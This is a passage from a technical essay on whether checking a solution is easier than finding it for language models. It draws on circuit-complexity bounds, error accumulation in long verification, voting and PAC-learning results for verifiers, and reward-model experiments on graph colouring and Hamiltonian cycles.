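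Feng and colleagues conclude that judging a response is "well within the capabilities of low-depth transformers", but their theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. The checkers in their experiments rank responses by the probability a model assigns to the text, without going through the steps.

### Other checks by the same measure

| Check | Work involved | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| 3-colouring, SAT assignment, path | Independent look-ups, then one AND or OR | AC0 |
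| Blocksworld plan | The latest change to each precondition | AC0 |
| Subset sum | Adding up the chosen numbers | TC0 |
| Factorisation | Multiplying the factors | TC0 |
| Satisfying input for an arbitrary circuit | Evaluating the circuit | Outside TC0 unless TC0 = P |

The Blocksworld row may be surprising, because Gemini checked plans by writing out the state after every action. But the check isn't serial by nature. Picking up block D requires that nothing lies on D, and the latest earlier action that changed this fact determines whether it holds. If no action changed it, the starting arrangement does. Each precondition therefore needs one look-up, and all the look-ups can happen at once. This works because a Blocksworld action always changes the same facts, whatever the rest of the table looks like. (If an earlier action was illegal, the plan is invalid anyway.)

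Subset sum asks whether some of the given numbers add up to a target, and the certificate is the selection of numbers. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can add $n$ numbers or multiply two long ones, although the carries make both look serial when done by hand. Multiplication confirms that a number is the product of two given factors. If the claim is that the factors are prime, the checker must also test them for primality, which the result for multiplication doesn't cover.

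The last row is an NP problem whose usual certificate is probably too hard for one pass. Given a circuit, the question is whether some input makes it output 1, and the certificate is such an input. To check it, one has to evaluate the circuit, and every problem in P translates into circuit evaluation. A constant-depth method would therefore make TC0 equal to P. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can evaluate TC0 circuits supplied in its prompt, but there the depth has a fixed limit. (Adding the value of every gate to the certificate makes this check shallow too, as a later section explains.)

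These rows depend partly on conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has ruled out TC0 = P. The ranking also doesn't match GPT-4's record. Arithmetic is above colouring in the table, but GPT-4 was far better at checking expressions for the Game of 24 than at checking colourings.

### Quick but serial

Polynomial time limits the total number of steps, while depth limits how many can happen one after another. A task can be solvable in polynomial time and still require many sequential steps.

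A die with twelve pentagonal faces can sit in 60 orientations. Working out its final orientation after a list of $n$ rotations is called the word problem for A5, the group of the die's 60 rotations. A program can track the orientation by looking up each rotation's result in a table, which takes $n$ look-ups. A parallel machine can combine neighbouring rotations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 7 rounds for 128 rotations. The number of rounds still grows with $n$, and nobody has found a constant-depth method. Such a method would make TC0, a class of constant-depth circuits, equal to NC1, a class of logarithmic-depth circuits. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ.

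Finding where a clock hand with 60 positions ends up after a list of $n$ moves also takes a program $n$ steps. But the order of the moves makes no difference, so a circuit can count how often each move occurs, which puts the problem in TC0.

If the solution is only the die's final orientation, checking it is about as serial as finding it, because a circuit that could check one proposed orientation could check all 60 in parallel and pick out the right one. This doesn't work for colourings, because a graph with 100 vertices has $3^{100}$ of them, too many to check in parallel.

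The limit on serial work may not matter for inputs of ordinary size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate how many layers are enough for tasks of this kind, which include the die. A transformer with 32 layers can handle sequences of up to 107 items and can decide which vertices are connected in graphs of up to 128 vertices. With 80 layers, it can handle sequences of up to about 440,000 items. The graphs that GPT-4 failed to check had at most 17 vertices.

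### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth, because each token starts a new pass that can use the results of earlier ones. Li and colleagues show that a transformer can simulate any circuit of $T$ gates this way, however deep, by writing $T$ tokens, one for each gate. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, a feed-forward network combines them, and the model outputs the result, much as the colouring checker fetches two colours and compares them.

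The length of a chain of thought must grow faster than $\log n$ to let the model compute more than a constant-depth circuit can. If it grows only like $\log n$, the number of possible chains is polynomial in $n$, so a circuit can examine all of them in parallel.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that transformers with a slightly modified architecture and polynomially many steps recognise exactly the problems in P. The checker in the definition of NP runs in polynomial time, so for every problem in NP, some transformer can run the checker in a chain of polynomial length. Transformers with chains of this length recognise no problems outside P, so although they can check a proposed 3-colouring, they could solve 3-colouring only if P = NP.

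This is the best theoretical support for the argument from NP to language models. Checking is easier than solving for transformers with a chain of thought, as a class, in the same sense as for Turing machines. But that class includes all the transformers that could exist, many of which no training run will produce.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on serial tasks, such as composing rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing. With a chain of partial results, even networks with few layers did well. In a control experiment, networks trained to predict the same partial results, but unable to write them down and read them back, did much worse on the serial tasks. The advantage therefore came largely from the extra serial computation, not just from the additional information in training.

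### Ceilings on average accuracy

The TC0 bound concerns worst cases. If one forward pass fails on a single input of each length, it does not solve the problem, yet its accuracy could be almost perfect. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore ask how often a shallow circuit can be right. They define the ceiling of a task as

$$\text{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C} \Pr\,[\,C(x,r) = y(x)\,],$$

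where $C$ ranges over circuits of depth at most $d$ and size at most $n^s$, $x$ is a random input, $r$ is a string of random bits that the circuit may use, and $y(x)$ is the right answer. Depth and size need fixed limits because a large enough circuit could store the answer to every input of a given length.

A fixed number of forward passes amounts to a shallow circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling for such circuits. The same holds if an experimenter lets a model write a chain and then replaces the chain with filler. The three-layer construction shows that the ceiling for the colouring check is 1. For the die, the ceiling is essentially 1/60, the accuracy of a random guess, assuming a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

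The proof for the die turns hard inputs into random ones. Given rotations $g_1, \ldots, g_n$, pick random rotations $h_0, \ldots, h_n$ and replace each $g_i$ with $h_{i-1}^{-1} g_i h_i$. The new list is uniformly random, but neighbouring $h$'s cancel in its product, leaving $h_0^{-1}(g_1 \cdots g_n)h_n$. Anyone who knows $h_0$ and $h_n$ can recover the original product. So if a shallow circuit did noticeably better than guessing on random lists, running it on many randomized versions of a list would give a shallow method that works for every list.

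He and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Models that wrote down the orientation after each rotation were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When filler replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to 1/60. Models trained without a chain, but with the correct orientation as a target at every position, could follow about 8 rotations with 2 layers, 30 with 4 and 110 with 8. (The longest lists had 128 rotations, so the last figure may partly reflect where the test stopped.)

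The filler result is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because accuracy also fell to 1/60 on the clock-hand task, whose accuracy ceiling is 1. The models had learned to answer from a chain, and they failed without one whether or not the task required it. The models trained without a chain are a better test, because at 128 items they still solved the clock-hand task but failed on the die task.

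The theorems also apply to models that grade another model's reasoning in one pass. A grader can check all the steps in parallel if the chain gives the orientation after every rotation, but it has to redo the rotations if the chain skips many at once. He and colleagues add that when a chain contains only its conclusion, any shallow checker would also be a shallow solver. This is right for the die, which has only 60 possible answers, but too strong as a general claim, because a bare colouring has a shallow check and no known shallow method of finding it.

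### Possible weights and trained weights

On a third task with 60 possible answers, training fell far short of what the architecture allows. The task uses a group called A4 × Z5, in which the order of the moves matters only in a limited way. Constant-depth circuits can solve it, so its accuracy ceiling is 100%. The transformers trained without a chain of thought reached 25% at 128 items. They had learned the part of the answer that depends only on how many times each move occurs, which leaves four possibilities, and they guessed among those.

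Larger models did poorly even on the clock task. He and colleagues described all three tasks in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3% on any task, even with lists of only four items. The ceiling can't explain the near-zero scores on the clock task. It also can't explain the failure on four rotations of the die, since a two-layer network trained on that task could follow eight. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B named the right final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. It had room for far more steps than it needed, so limited depth doesn't explain these errors.

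A theorem about what transformers can compute covers every setting of the weights, so an impossibility result applies to GPT-4 if GPT-4 fits the theorem's assumptions. A construction shows only that some network could do the task. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking these theorems to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

Checking a 3-colouring takes constant depth, so the limit on what one pass can compute, proposed at the start of this section, does not explain why GPT-4 rejected valid colourings. It also does not explain why GPT-4 still rejected most valid colourings when it could reason step by step.

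Circuit classes also give no error rates for a checker that follows roughly the right procedure but sometimes makes mistakes. The three-layer checker would never report an edge that isn't in the graph, whereas GPT-4 often did. In this theory, a network that looks up each colour correctly 99% of the time counts the same as one that guesses, because neither solves the problem.

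## Ease as reliable execution: many small checks without a slip

A checker that reads each edge correctly 99% of the time accepts a valid colouring of the five-vertex graph, which has six edges, about 94% of the time. If the graph has 200 edges, the same checker accepts a valid colouring only 13% of the time. The checking circuit is equally shallow in both cases, but the larger graph has many more edges to misread.

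### Two error rates per constraint

A simple probability model shows how slips add up. It is only an illustration and doesn't describe any particular network. A certificate has $m$ constraints to satisfy, such as the edges of a graph or the clauses of a formula. The checker reads each constraint once and accepts the certificate if it finds no violation. It misreads a satisfied constraint as violated with probability $e$ and misses a violated one with probability $d$, and no reading affects any other. Then

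$$P(\text{accept a valid certificate}) = (1-e)^m, \qquad P(\text{accept one with } k \text{ violations}) = (1-e)^{m-k}\,d^k.$$

With $m = 30$, $e = 0.02$ and $d = 0.2$, a valid certificate passes 55% of the time, one with a single violation 11% of the time, and one with two violations about 2% of the time. With $m = 200$ and the same error rates, a valid certificate passes less than 2% of the time. So a model that is nearly perfect on each constraint can still reject most long valid certificates.

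The two kinds of error have different effects because a single false alarm is enough for a rejection. The checker has a chance to raise one at every satisfied constraint, so for long certificates nearly everything depends on $e$:

| Constraints | Valid certificates accepted, $e$ = 2% | $e$ = 0.1% | $e$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 55% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 82% | 98% |
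| 1,000 | almost none | 37% | 90% |

Such a checker can still have a high verifier gain. For any $m$, a valid certificate is $(1-e)/d$ times as likely to pass as one with a single violation, which is 4.9 times in this example. But at 200 constraints, a solver would need to supply about 57 valid certificates on average to get one accepted.

### Noisy checking and GPT-4's verdicts

Under the model, valid certificates must pass more often than invalid ones whenever the checker clears a satisfied constraint more often than a violated one. GPT-4's first colouring verdicts showed the opposite pattern, accepting 5 of 118 valid colourings (4.2%) and 25 of 382 invalid ones (6.5%).

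The comparison needs correcting because 100 of the invalid colourings have no clash and only use one colour too many. A checker that looked only at edges would accept these as often as valid ones. The graphs have 24 edges on average, so accepting 4.2% of valid colourings corresponds to an $e$ of about 12%. With $d = 0.2$, the model then predicts about four acceptances among the colourings with a surplus colour and at most three among the 282 with a clash. That is at most about seven in total, compared with the 25 that occurred. The 4.2% rate is based on only five acceptances, but even doubling it raises the prediction only to about 14.

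A checker that accepted 6% of colourings at random would do slightly better, accepting about 7 valid and 23 invalid ones, compared with the actual 5 and 25. Noisy checking alone therefore does not explain those verdicts.

GPT-4 tends to invent edges, which suggests a variant of the model in which false alarms come from pairs of vertices instead of listed edges. A valid colouring of 14 vertices that uses its three colours 5, 5 and 4 times has 26 pairs of vertices with the same colour. A checker that invents an edge between each such pair with probability 10% accepts the colouring 6% of the time. This variant explains the low acceptance rate, but real clashes should still lower the rate further, and they did not.

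GPT-4's explanations look like guesses about such pairs. Only 2 of its 100 replies about correct colourings were free of invented edges and misstated colours, compared with 66 of 100 for randomly coloured graphs, which averaged more than seven clashes each. Stechly and colleagues point out that a guess is more likely to hit a real clash when a graph has many.

The step-by-step verdicts fit the model much better. GPT-4 accepted 40% of the valid colourings, which corresponds to an $e$ of just under 4%. At that rate it should have accepted about 40 of the 100 colourings with a surplus colour. It accepted 41 invalid colourings of all kinds. If most of those 41 had only a surplus colour, GPT-4 was checking edges with some random error but rarely missed a clash.

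### How accuracy falls with length

The same arithmetic applies to any long task in which one slip ruins the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a run of $t$ steps has no errors with probability $p^t$. Half of all runs fail by step $\ln 0.5/\ln p$, which is step 69 for $p = 99\%$ and step 693 for $p = 99.9\%$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that a tiny improvement in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

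The test task requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. The model then receives words from the dictionary and has to keep a running total of their values. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But when they had to answer at once, without a chain of thought, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested was getting fewer than half of its runs right within 15 turns.

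A constant error rate doesn't explain this, because accuracy on individual turns also fell. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect after a correct history but still did worse after a flawed one. Qwen3 models with their trained reasoning switched on did equally well even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less prone to continue a pattern, or that they may benefit because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns.

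Models could also add up far more words in a single turn when they had room to reason. The table gives the largest number of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last two columns apply the constant-rate formula, treating one addition as equivalent to checking one constraint.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step | Valid certificates accepted, 200 constraints |
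|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 | 98% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 | 90% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without a chain of thought | 6 at most | 1 in 27 or worse | under 0.1% |

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100 steps. The figures for the largest models come from only 20 to 50 runs each, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the gap between the first and last rows is so wide that GPT-4's 2023 colouring verdicts, most of which it gave with little or no working, are a poor guide to what a reasoning model can check.

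An edge check needs two look-ups where an addition needs one, but the checker has no running total to maintain and only has to remember whether it has found a clash. When Sinha and colleagues tested look-ups and additions separately, models were almost perfect at both over long runs, and most errors came from updating the total. This suggests that checking a colouring might be more reliable than the table implies, though the study did not test that task.

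Reasoning training helped much less on puzzles in *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which asked twelve models to rearrange a row of 8 to 16 items by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. Its accuracy fell below 50% at about 22 swaps, compared with 27 for Claude Opus 4.5, 29 for o3 and 31 for o3-mini. The reasoning models were set to medium effort.

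These puzzles require a model to find the swaps as well as carry them out, so the decline is partly due to harder search. But the models also lost track of their own moves. Guo and colleagues compared the arrangements the models wrote down with those their swaps would have produced. The overlap fell from 83% at depth 5 to 23% at depth 30. A single slip in such a puzzle can make every later arrangement wrong, whereas misreading one edge of a graph doesn't make the next edge harder to check.

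For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues fit an error rate that starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each step. This gives the observed 34% accuracy after 30 steps, whereas a constant 2% would give 55%. They attribute the growth to a limit of the architecture, mainly because fine-tuning on worked solutions improved accuracy by less than one point. However, they fine-tuned only one 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples, which is weak evidence for a claim about transformers in general.

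Two other studies also found that accuracy declines steadily as the number of steps grows. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), models following arithmetic procedures were on average about 43 percentage points less accurate with 95 steps than with 5, and they rarely recovered after a wrong first answer. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), a formula that assumes a constant success rate per step accounts for over 90% of the variation in accuracy in two of the three domains. According to the paper, this formula tends to overestimate accuracy on long tasks, because an early error corrupts the context for later steps.

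That warning matters less for certificates. Once a checker has raised one false alarm, more false alarms can't make the verdict worse. If errors cluster while the average rate stays the same, more valid certificates pass. Suppose a checker misreads 2% of satisfied constraints because it misreads all of them in 2% of runs and none in the rest. It then accepts 98% of valid certificates at any length, whereas with independent errors it would accept only 55% at 30 constraints.

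### Running the check again

If a check gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict of 11 runs is wrong only 8% of the time. Taking a majority doesn't remove errors that all the runs share. Suppose every run is wrong on the same tenth of the certificates, and independent errors on the rest bring the overall error rate to 30%. The majority verdict of 11 runs is then wrong 12% of the time, and adding more runs can't bring this below 10%.

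Majority voting raises the error rate when a single run is wrong more than half the time. GPT-4 rejected 60% of valid colourings when it reasoned step by step. If every valid colouring had this chance of rejection, a majority of 11 independent runs would reject 76%. A lower threshold for acceptance could work better, because GPT-4 accepted only 11% of invalid colourings. If errors were independent and equally likely within each group, requiring only 3 approvals out of 11 would accept 88% of valid colourings and still only about 11% of invalid ones. Independent errors would be hard to get in practice, and impossible at the temperature of zero used in those tests.

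It also matters which part of the check one repeats. Here are four procedures for a certificate with 200 constraints, with $e = 0.02$, $d = 0.2$ and independent errors:

| Procedure | Readings for a valid certificate | Valid certificates accepted | Certificates with one violation accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 200 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Majority of 11 complete passes | 2,200 | almost none | almost none |
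| One pass, with a second look at each reported violation | 204 | 92% | 33% |
| Repeated readings of each constraint until one verdict leads by three | about 625 | 99.8% | 1.5% |

Voting on complete passes wastes much work because almost every pass contains a false alarm. Rechecking each reported violation adds only about four readings, but it also gives the checker another chance to dismiss a real violation. The last procedure works best because each reading is right more than half the time even before voting.

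Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this kind of vote at every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A system with a 1% error rate would expect to fail after about 100 of them. The researchers gave each move to a separate model call that saw only what it needed for that move, and sampled answers until one led the others by $k$ votes. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

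$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

This approaches 1 as $k$ grows if $p$ is above one half, and 0 if $p$ is below it. The system also discarded replies with warning signs, such as a malformed answer, on the theory that these signs accompany errors that other replies might share. It made every move correctly, using relatively small models with no reasoning training.

Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that majority voting barely improved Gemma 3's running totals. In one of their tests, models had to add two words per turn without a chain of thought, which they could hardly do. Voting can't correct a step that a model usually gets wrong. All the samples also followed the same conversation history, including any errors in it. Asking models to verify their earlier totals at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first but used up its context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes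 made arithmetic mistakes during the verification.

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for choosing between candidate answers in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. If a model prefers the better of two candidates with probability $\tfrac12 + \sigma$, a majority of $r$ independent comparisons is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. A weak preference is enough in principle but can require many comparisons. For one set of software repairs, they measured an average $\sigma$ of 0.04, or 0.09 when the model could also read the surrounding code. At those values, the bound falls to 5% after about 940 and 185 comparisons, respectively. Because these are averages, some pairs may have a $\sigma$ of zero or less, and repetition won't help with those.

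In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight patches for each of 500 software problems. Choosing a patch by comparing each pair once solved 75.5% of the problems, and comparing each pair three times solved 76.2%. Further judging added little. A perfect selector would have solved 79.0%, so the remaining errors may be ones the comparisons shared, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Soundness against every string

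A measured false acceptance rate is an average over the wrong solutions in a test set. Even a low average is a much weaker guarantee than soundness in the definition of NP, which requires the verifier to reject every string offered as a certificate for an instance outside the language.

The five-vertex graph with the extra edge AD has no 3-colouring. If a model accepts each of the 243 candidates independently with a probability of only 1%, the chance that it accepts at least one is 91%. A search that tried the candidates in turn and stopped at the first acceptance would usually report, wrongly, that the graph has a 3-colouring.

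Choosing answers by a checker's approval therefore selects the checker's mistakes along with the right answers. If a solver never solves a certain problem and the checker accepts 1% of its wrong answers, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one approved wrong answer. A stronger search makes this worse because it finds more of the wrong answers the checker would accept. Sunkaraneni and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem on school mathematics. As they raised the number of candidates from two to eight, the share of cases in which several candidates tied for the critic's top score rose from 56% to 93%, and the critic's scores became less useful for choosing among them.

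Randomness doesn't have to weaken soundness. Repeating Freivalds' check of a matrix product works against every wrong matrix, even one designed by an adversary, because the checker picks its random vectors after the solver has committed to an answer. Sampling a language model twenty times gives no such guarantee, since it may accept some wrong certificates every time.

### Writing the check as a program

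A model that can run code can write the ten-line program from the first section and report its result instead of going through the edges itself. If the program is correct, $e$ and $d$ are both zero, whether the graph has six edges or six thousand, because the program makes no random slips. It then has to be easy for the model to state the check correctly and pass the right data to the program.

The check for a colouring is simple to state, but a program can still leave part of it out. A program that only looped over the edges would accept the 100 colourings with an extra colour. Stechly and colleagues counted those as invalid, so their scoring must have included more than the single loop they describe. A program that didn't test which colours appear would also accept red, green, blue and yellow for A, B, C and D in the graph that has no 3-colouring. It would make this mistake every time,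 so running it again wouldn't help.

The model can also make mistakes when passing data to its code. If it copies 200 edges from the prompt, it has 200 chances to miscopy one, so the length of the certificate matters again. Code that reads the graph and colouring directly from a file avoids this.

Published evidence on delegation mostly concerns solving. In Guo and colleagues' study, models solved between 17% and 42% of the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, and access to an exact puzzle solver raised this to between 76% and 94%. (One of the three researchers discloses ties to AI companies that may have a commercial interest in tool use.) The remaining failures came from formatting, parsing and copying. Even with the solver, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 82% as the puzzles got deeper, perhaps because it had longer solutions to copy out. Because the researchers supplied the solver,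 these figures measure how well models use a correct program, not how often they write one.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 44 kinds of generated problem, including graph colouring and SAT. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5, 16% for GPT-5-mini and 44% for GPT-5-nano. This suggests that the smallest model gains most from letting tools carry out the steps, but the comparison doesn't separate errors in stating a problem from errors in working it out.

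Neither study reports how often models write a correct checker. One could measure this by asking a model for many independent checking programs and comparing their outputs with those of a program known to be correct. The test cases should include uncoloured vertices, more colours than permitted and graphs without edges, as well as adjacent vertices that share a colour, because a program that omits a condition may still be right about every random colouring that uses only the permitted colours.

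## Ease as learnability: what training lets a model check

A programmer can write a checking rule directly into a program, but a language model has to learn one from examples. Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps to fit those examples, and it may not produce a procedure for checking colourings or plans. The constant-depth constructions described earlier show that suitable weights exist, but not how many examples a learner needs or whether gradual adjustment ever reaches those weights.

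### How many examples a learner needs

Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning gives a way to count the examples a learner needs. The learner receives $m$ examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution, each labelled valid or invalid, and outputs a checker. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that checker must misclassify at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples from the same distribution.

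Suppose the right checker belongs to a finite class $H$, and the learner picks any member of $H$ that fits all its examples. A checker with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits one random example with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and all $m$ of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such bad checkers, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ when

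$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the class size, so even huge classes need few examples. With 128 possible characters, there are about $10^{527}$ programs of up to 250 characters, including the short colouring program from the first section, but 122,000 labelled colourings are enough for $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$. The guarantee holds only for colourings drawn from the same distribution as the examples. If fewer than 1% of colourings in that distribution are valid, a program that rejects everything satisfies the guarantee.

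The bound also assumes that the learner can find a program that fits, but nobody can try $10^{527}$ programs. For a neural network, the bound is too loose to be useful. A billion weights of 16 bits each allow $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings, for which the bound would call for about a trillion labelled examples. Networks often learn from far fewer, for reasons that this calculation doesn't capture.

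### Learning to check a chain of reasoning

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies PAC learning to checkers that read a solution step by step. The checker decides whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It accepts the solution if every step passes and otherwise reports the first faulty one. A "simple verifier", as the paper defines it, must do this with few errors on solutions like those in its training data, and the bound above applies unchanged.

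In use, though, the chains soon stop resembling the training data. If the verifier rejects the fifth step, a solver can replace that step and try again until the chain passes. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal, the trustable verifier, which for most problems accepts no faulty chain, wherever the chain came from. This is close to soundness in the definition of NP, except that it allows failures on a small share of problems.

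The number of training examples needed for the stricter goal depends on how many correct chains a problem has. If there are only a few and the training data contain all of them, any other chain counts as an error, and the number of examples again grows with $\log|H|$. If there are many and the data contain one random correct chain per problem, the number can grow in proportion to $|H|$.

The proof uses a single problem whose possible chains fall into $|H|$ blocks. All the chains in one unknown block are faulty, and the rest are correct. Each candidate checker rejects a different block. A correct chain in the training data rules out only its own block as the faulty one, so with a million candidates, 250,000 training chains leave at least 750,000 blocks that could be faulty. Any checker that accepts at least half of the correct chains then has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting faulty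 ones too. For a simple verifier, about 1,800 examples would be enough at $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$.

This worst case is artificial, because learning about one block reveals nothing about the others. Many real rules consist of parts that a learner can learn separately. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a river-crossing puzzle. The paper also drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Problems and solutions can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, and the learner is judged by how many mistakes it makes. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most $\log_2|H|$ mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of them. A learner that must never accept a faulty chain can be forced into $|H|-1$ mistakes.

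In the classic version of the puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. Without the farmer there, the fox will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the corn. There are 16 ways to distribute the farmer and his goods over the two banks. Suppose the learner is given these 16 arrangements but not told which moves between them are legal. It starts with an empty list of legal moves and accepts a solution only if every move is on the list. Whenever it wrongly rejects a move, it adds that move to the list.

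This learner never accepts an illegal move and makes at most one mistake per legal move. The classic puzzle has 20 legal moves, counting crossings in both directions, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. If any of the 240 ordered pairs of arrangements could have been a legal move, the learner has identified one rule book out of $2^{240}$ possible ones. A colouring rule has similarly small parts, because each edge passes or fails independently of the others.

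Checking is easier than solving only if the checker doesn't have to judge too much. In their 2025 paper, Balcan and colleagues consider SAT formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment, where each step of a solution sets one variable. One pass through the clauses is enough to check the finished assignment. But a checker that could reject the first wrong setting could also be used to find the assignment. A solver could set each variable to true in turn and switch it to false if the checker rejected it, which would solve a formula with 100 variables in 100 checks. A fast checker of this kind would therefore give a fast solver, which a standard conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP rules out.

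### A network that recognises cycles but cannot write them

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a graph that visits every vertex once. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete, and the certificate is the order in which the cycle visits the vertices. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model to recognise such cycles. A reward model is a network that scores responses so that developers can choose between them or train on the scores. Both kinds started from Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters.

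An explicit reward model adds a small layer that converts the network's internal representation of a prompt and response into a number. An implicit reward model needs no extra layer, because it derives the score from the probability that the language model gives to the response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this training, and $\beta$ a positive constant. An implicit reward model is still a language model, so it can also write responses. Earlier researchers had suggested that it is a worse judge because it has to learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues wanted to test that explanation.

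Each graph contained a random cycle through its 10 vertices, and each remaining pair of vertices was joined with probability 0.2, giving about 17 edges in total. Each training example contained a graph, a vertex order that forms a Hamiltonian cycle and one that doesn't. Training pushed the score of the correct order above the score of the incorrect one. There were 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples.

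Both kinds of model ranked every training pair correctly. On the test graphs, the explicit model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit model 99.3%, averaged over three runs. When sampled once for each training and test graph, the implicit model never produced a Hamiltonian cycle. Results were similar for graphs with 8 or 12 vertices and for graphs with fewer or more edges.

This is the clearest case of the asymmetry between checking and solving in a network trained to check. It also shows that a small network can check a proposed cycle in a single forward pass, without a chain of thought. The order of the text probably helped, because the network needs to find one edge for each pair of neighbours in the cycle, and the edges come earlier in the prompt.

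However, the test was fairly easy. Choosing the better of two orders is easier than giving a verdict on one, and the ranking scores don't translate into false acceptance or false rejection rates. The difficulty also depends on which wrong orders are used. A random order of the 10 vertices would have about six neighbouring pairs with no edge between them, so a network could spot it with a rough count, but an order with only one missing edge would be harder to detect.

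The generation score, no successes in some 1,200 attempts, is what guessing would produce. Graphs built this way have on average about 11 of the 181,440 possible Hamiltonian cycles, so a random order succeeds about once in 16,000 attempts. But nobody trained the network to write cycles. A fair comparison of how hard the two skills are to learn would require training another copy of Pythia-1B on the same 1,000 graphs with the cycles as target answers. The experiment shows that a network can learn to check without learning to solve, but not how well it would have solved with the right training.

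### Why ranking need not bring generating

Razin and colleagues also prove that an implicit reward model can rank perfectly while its chance of writing a correct answer stays tiny. A short construction shows why. Take the original model and multiply the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\delta$ is now the desired gap between scores. Then divide all probabilities by a constant $Z$ so that they add up to 1:

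$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z} \times \begin{cases} e^{\delta/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every correct response now scores exactly $\delta$ more than every wrong one. Since $Z$ is at least 1, the total probability of a correct response has grown by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that factor is 1,000 and the original model wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model writes one about once in a billion. It ranks all responses correctly, but it produces correct ones too rarely to be usable as a solver.

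The score measures a change in probability, regardless of the starting level. The theorem proves that such a model exists, and the Hamiltonian cycle experiment shows that gradient training can find something close to it, at least for small graphs.

### An easy check that training may never find

Suppose a certificate is a string of 40 bits, and it is valid if an even number of ten particular bits are 1. Anyone who knows the ten positions can check a string in seconds. A learner that sees only strings and verdicts has to find the positions, and there are

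$$\binom{40}{10} = 847{,}660{,}528$$

possible sets of ten.

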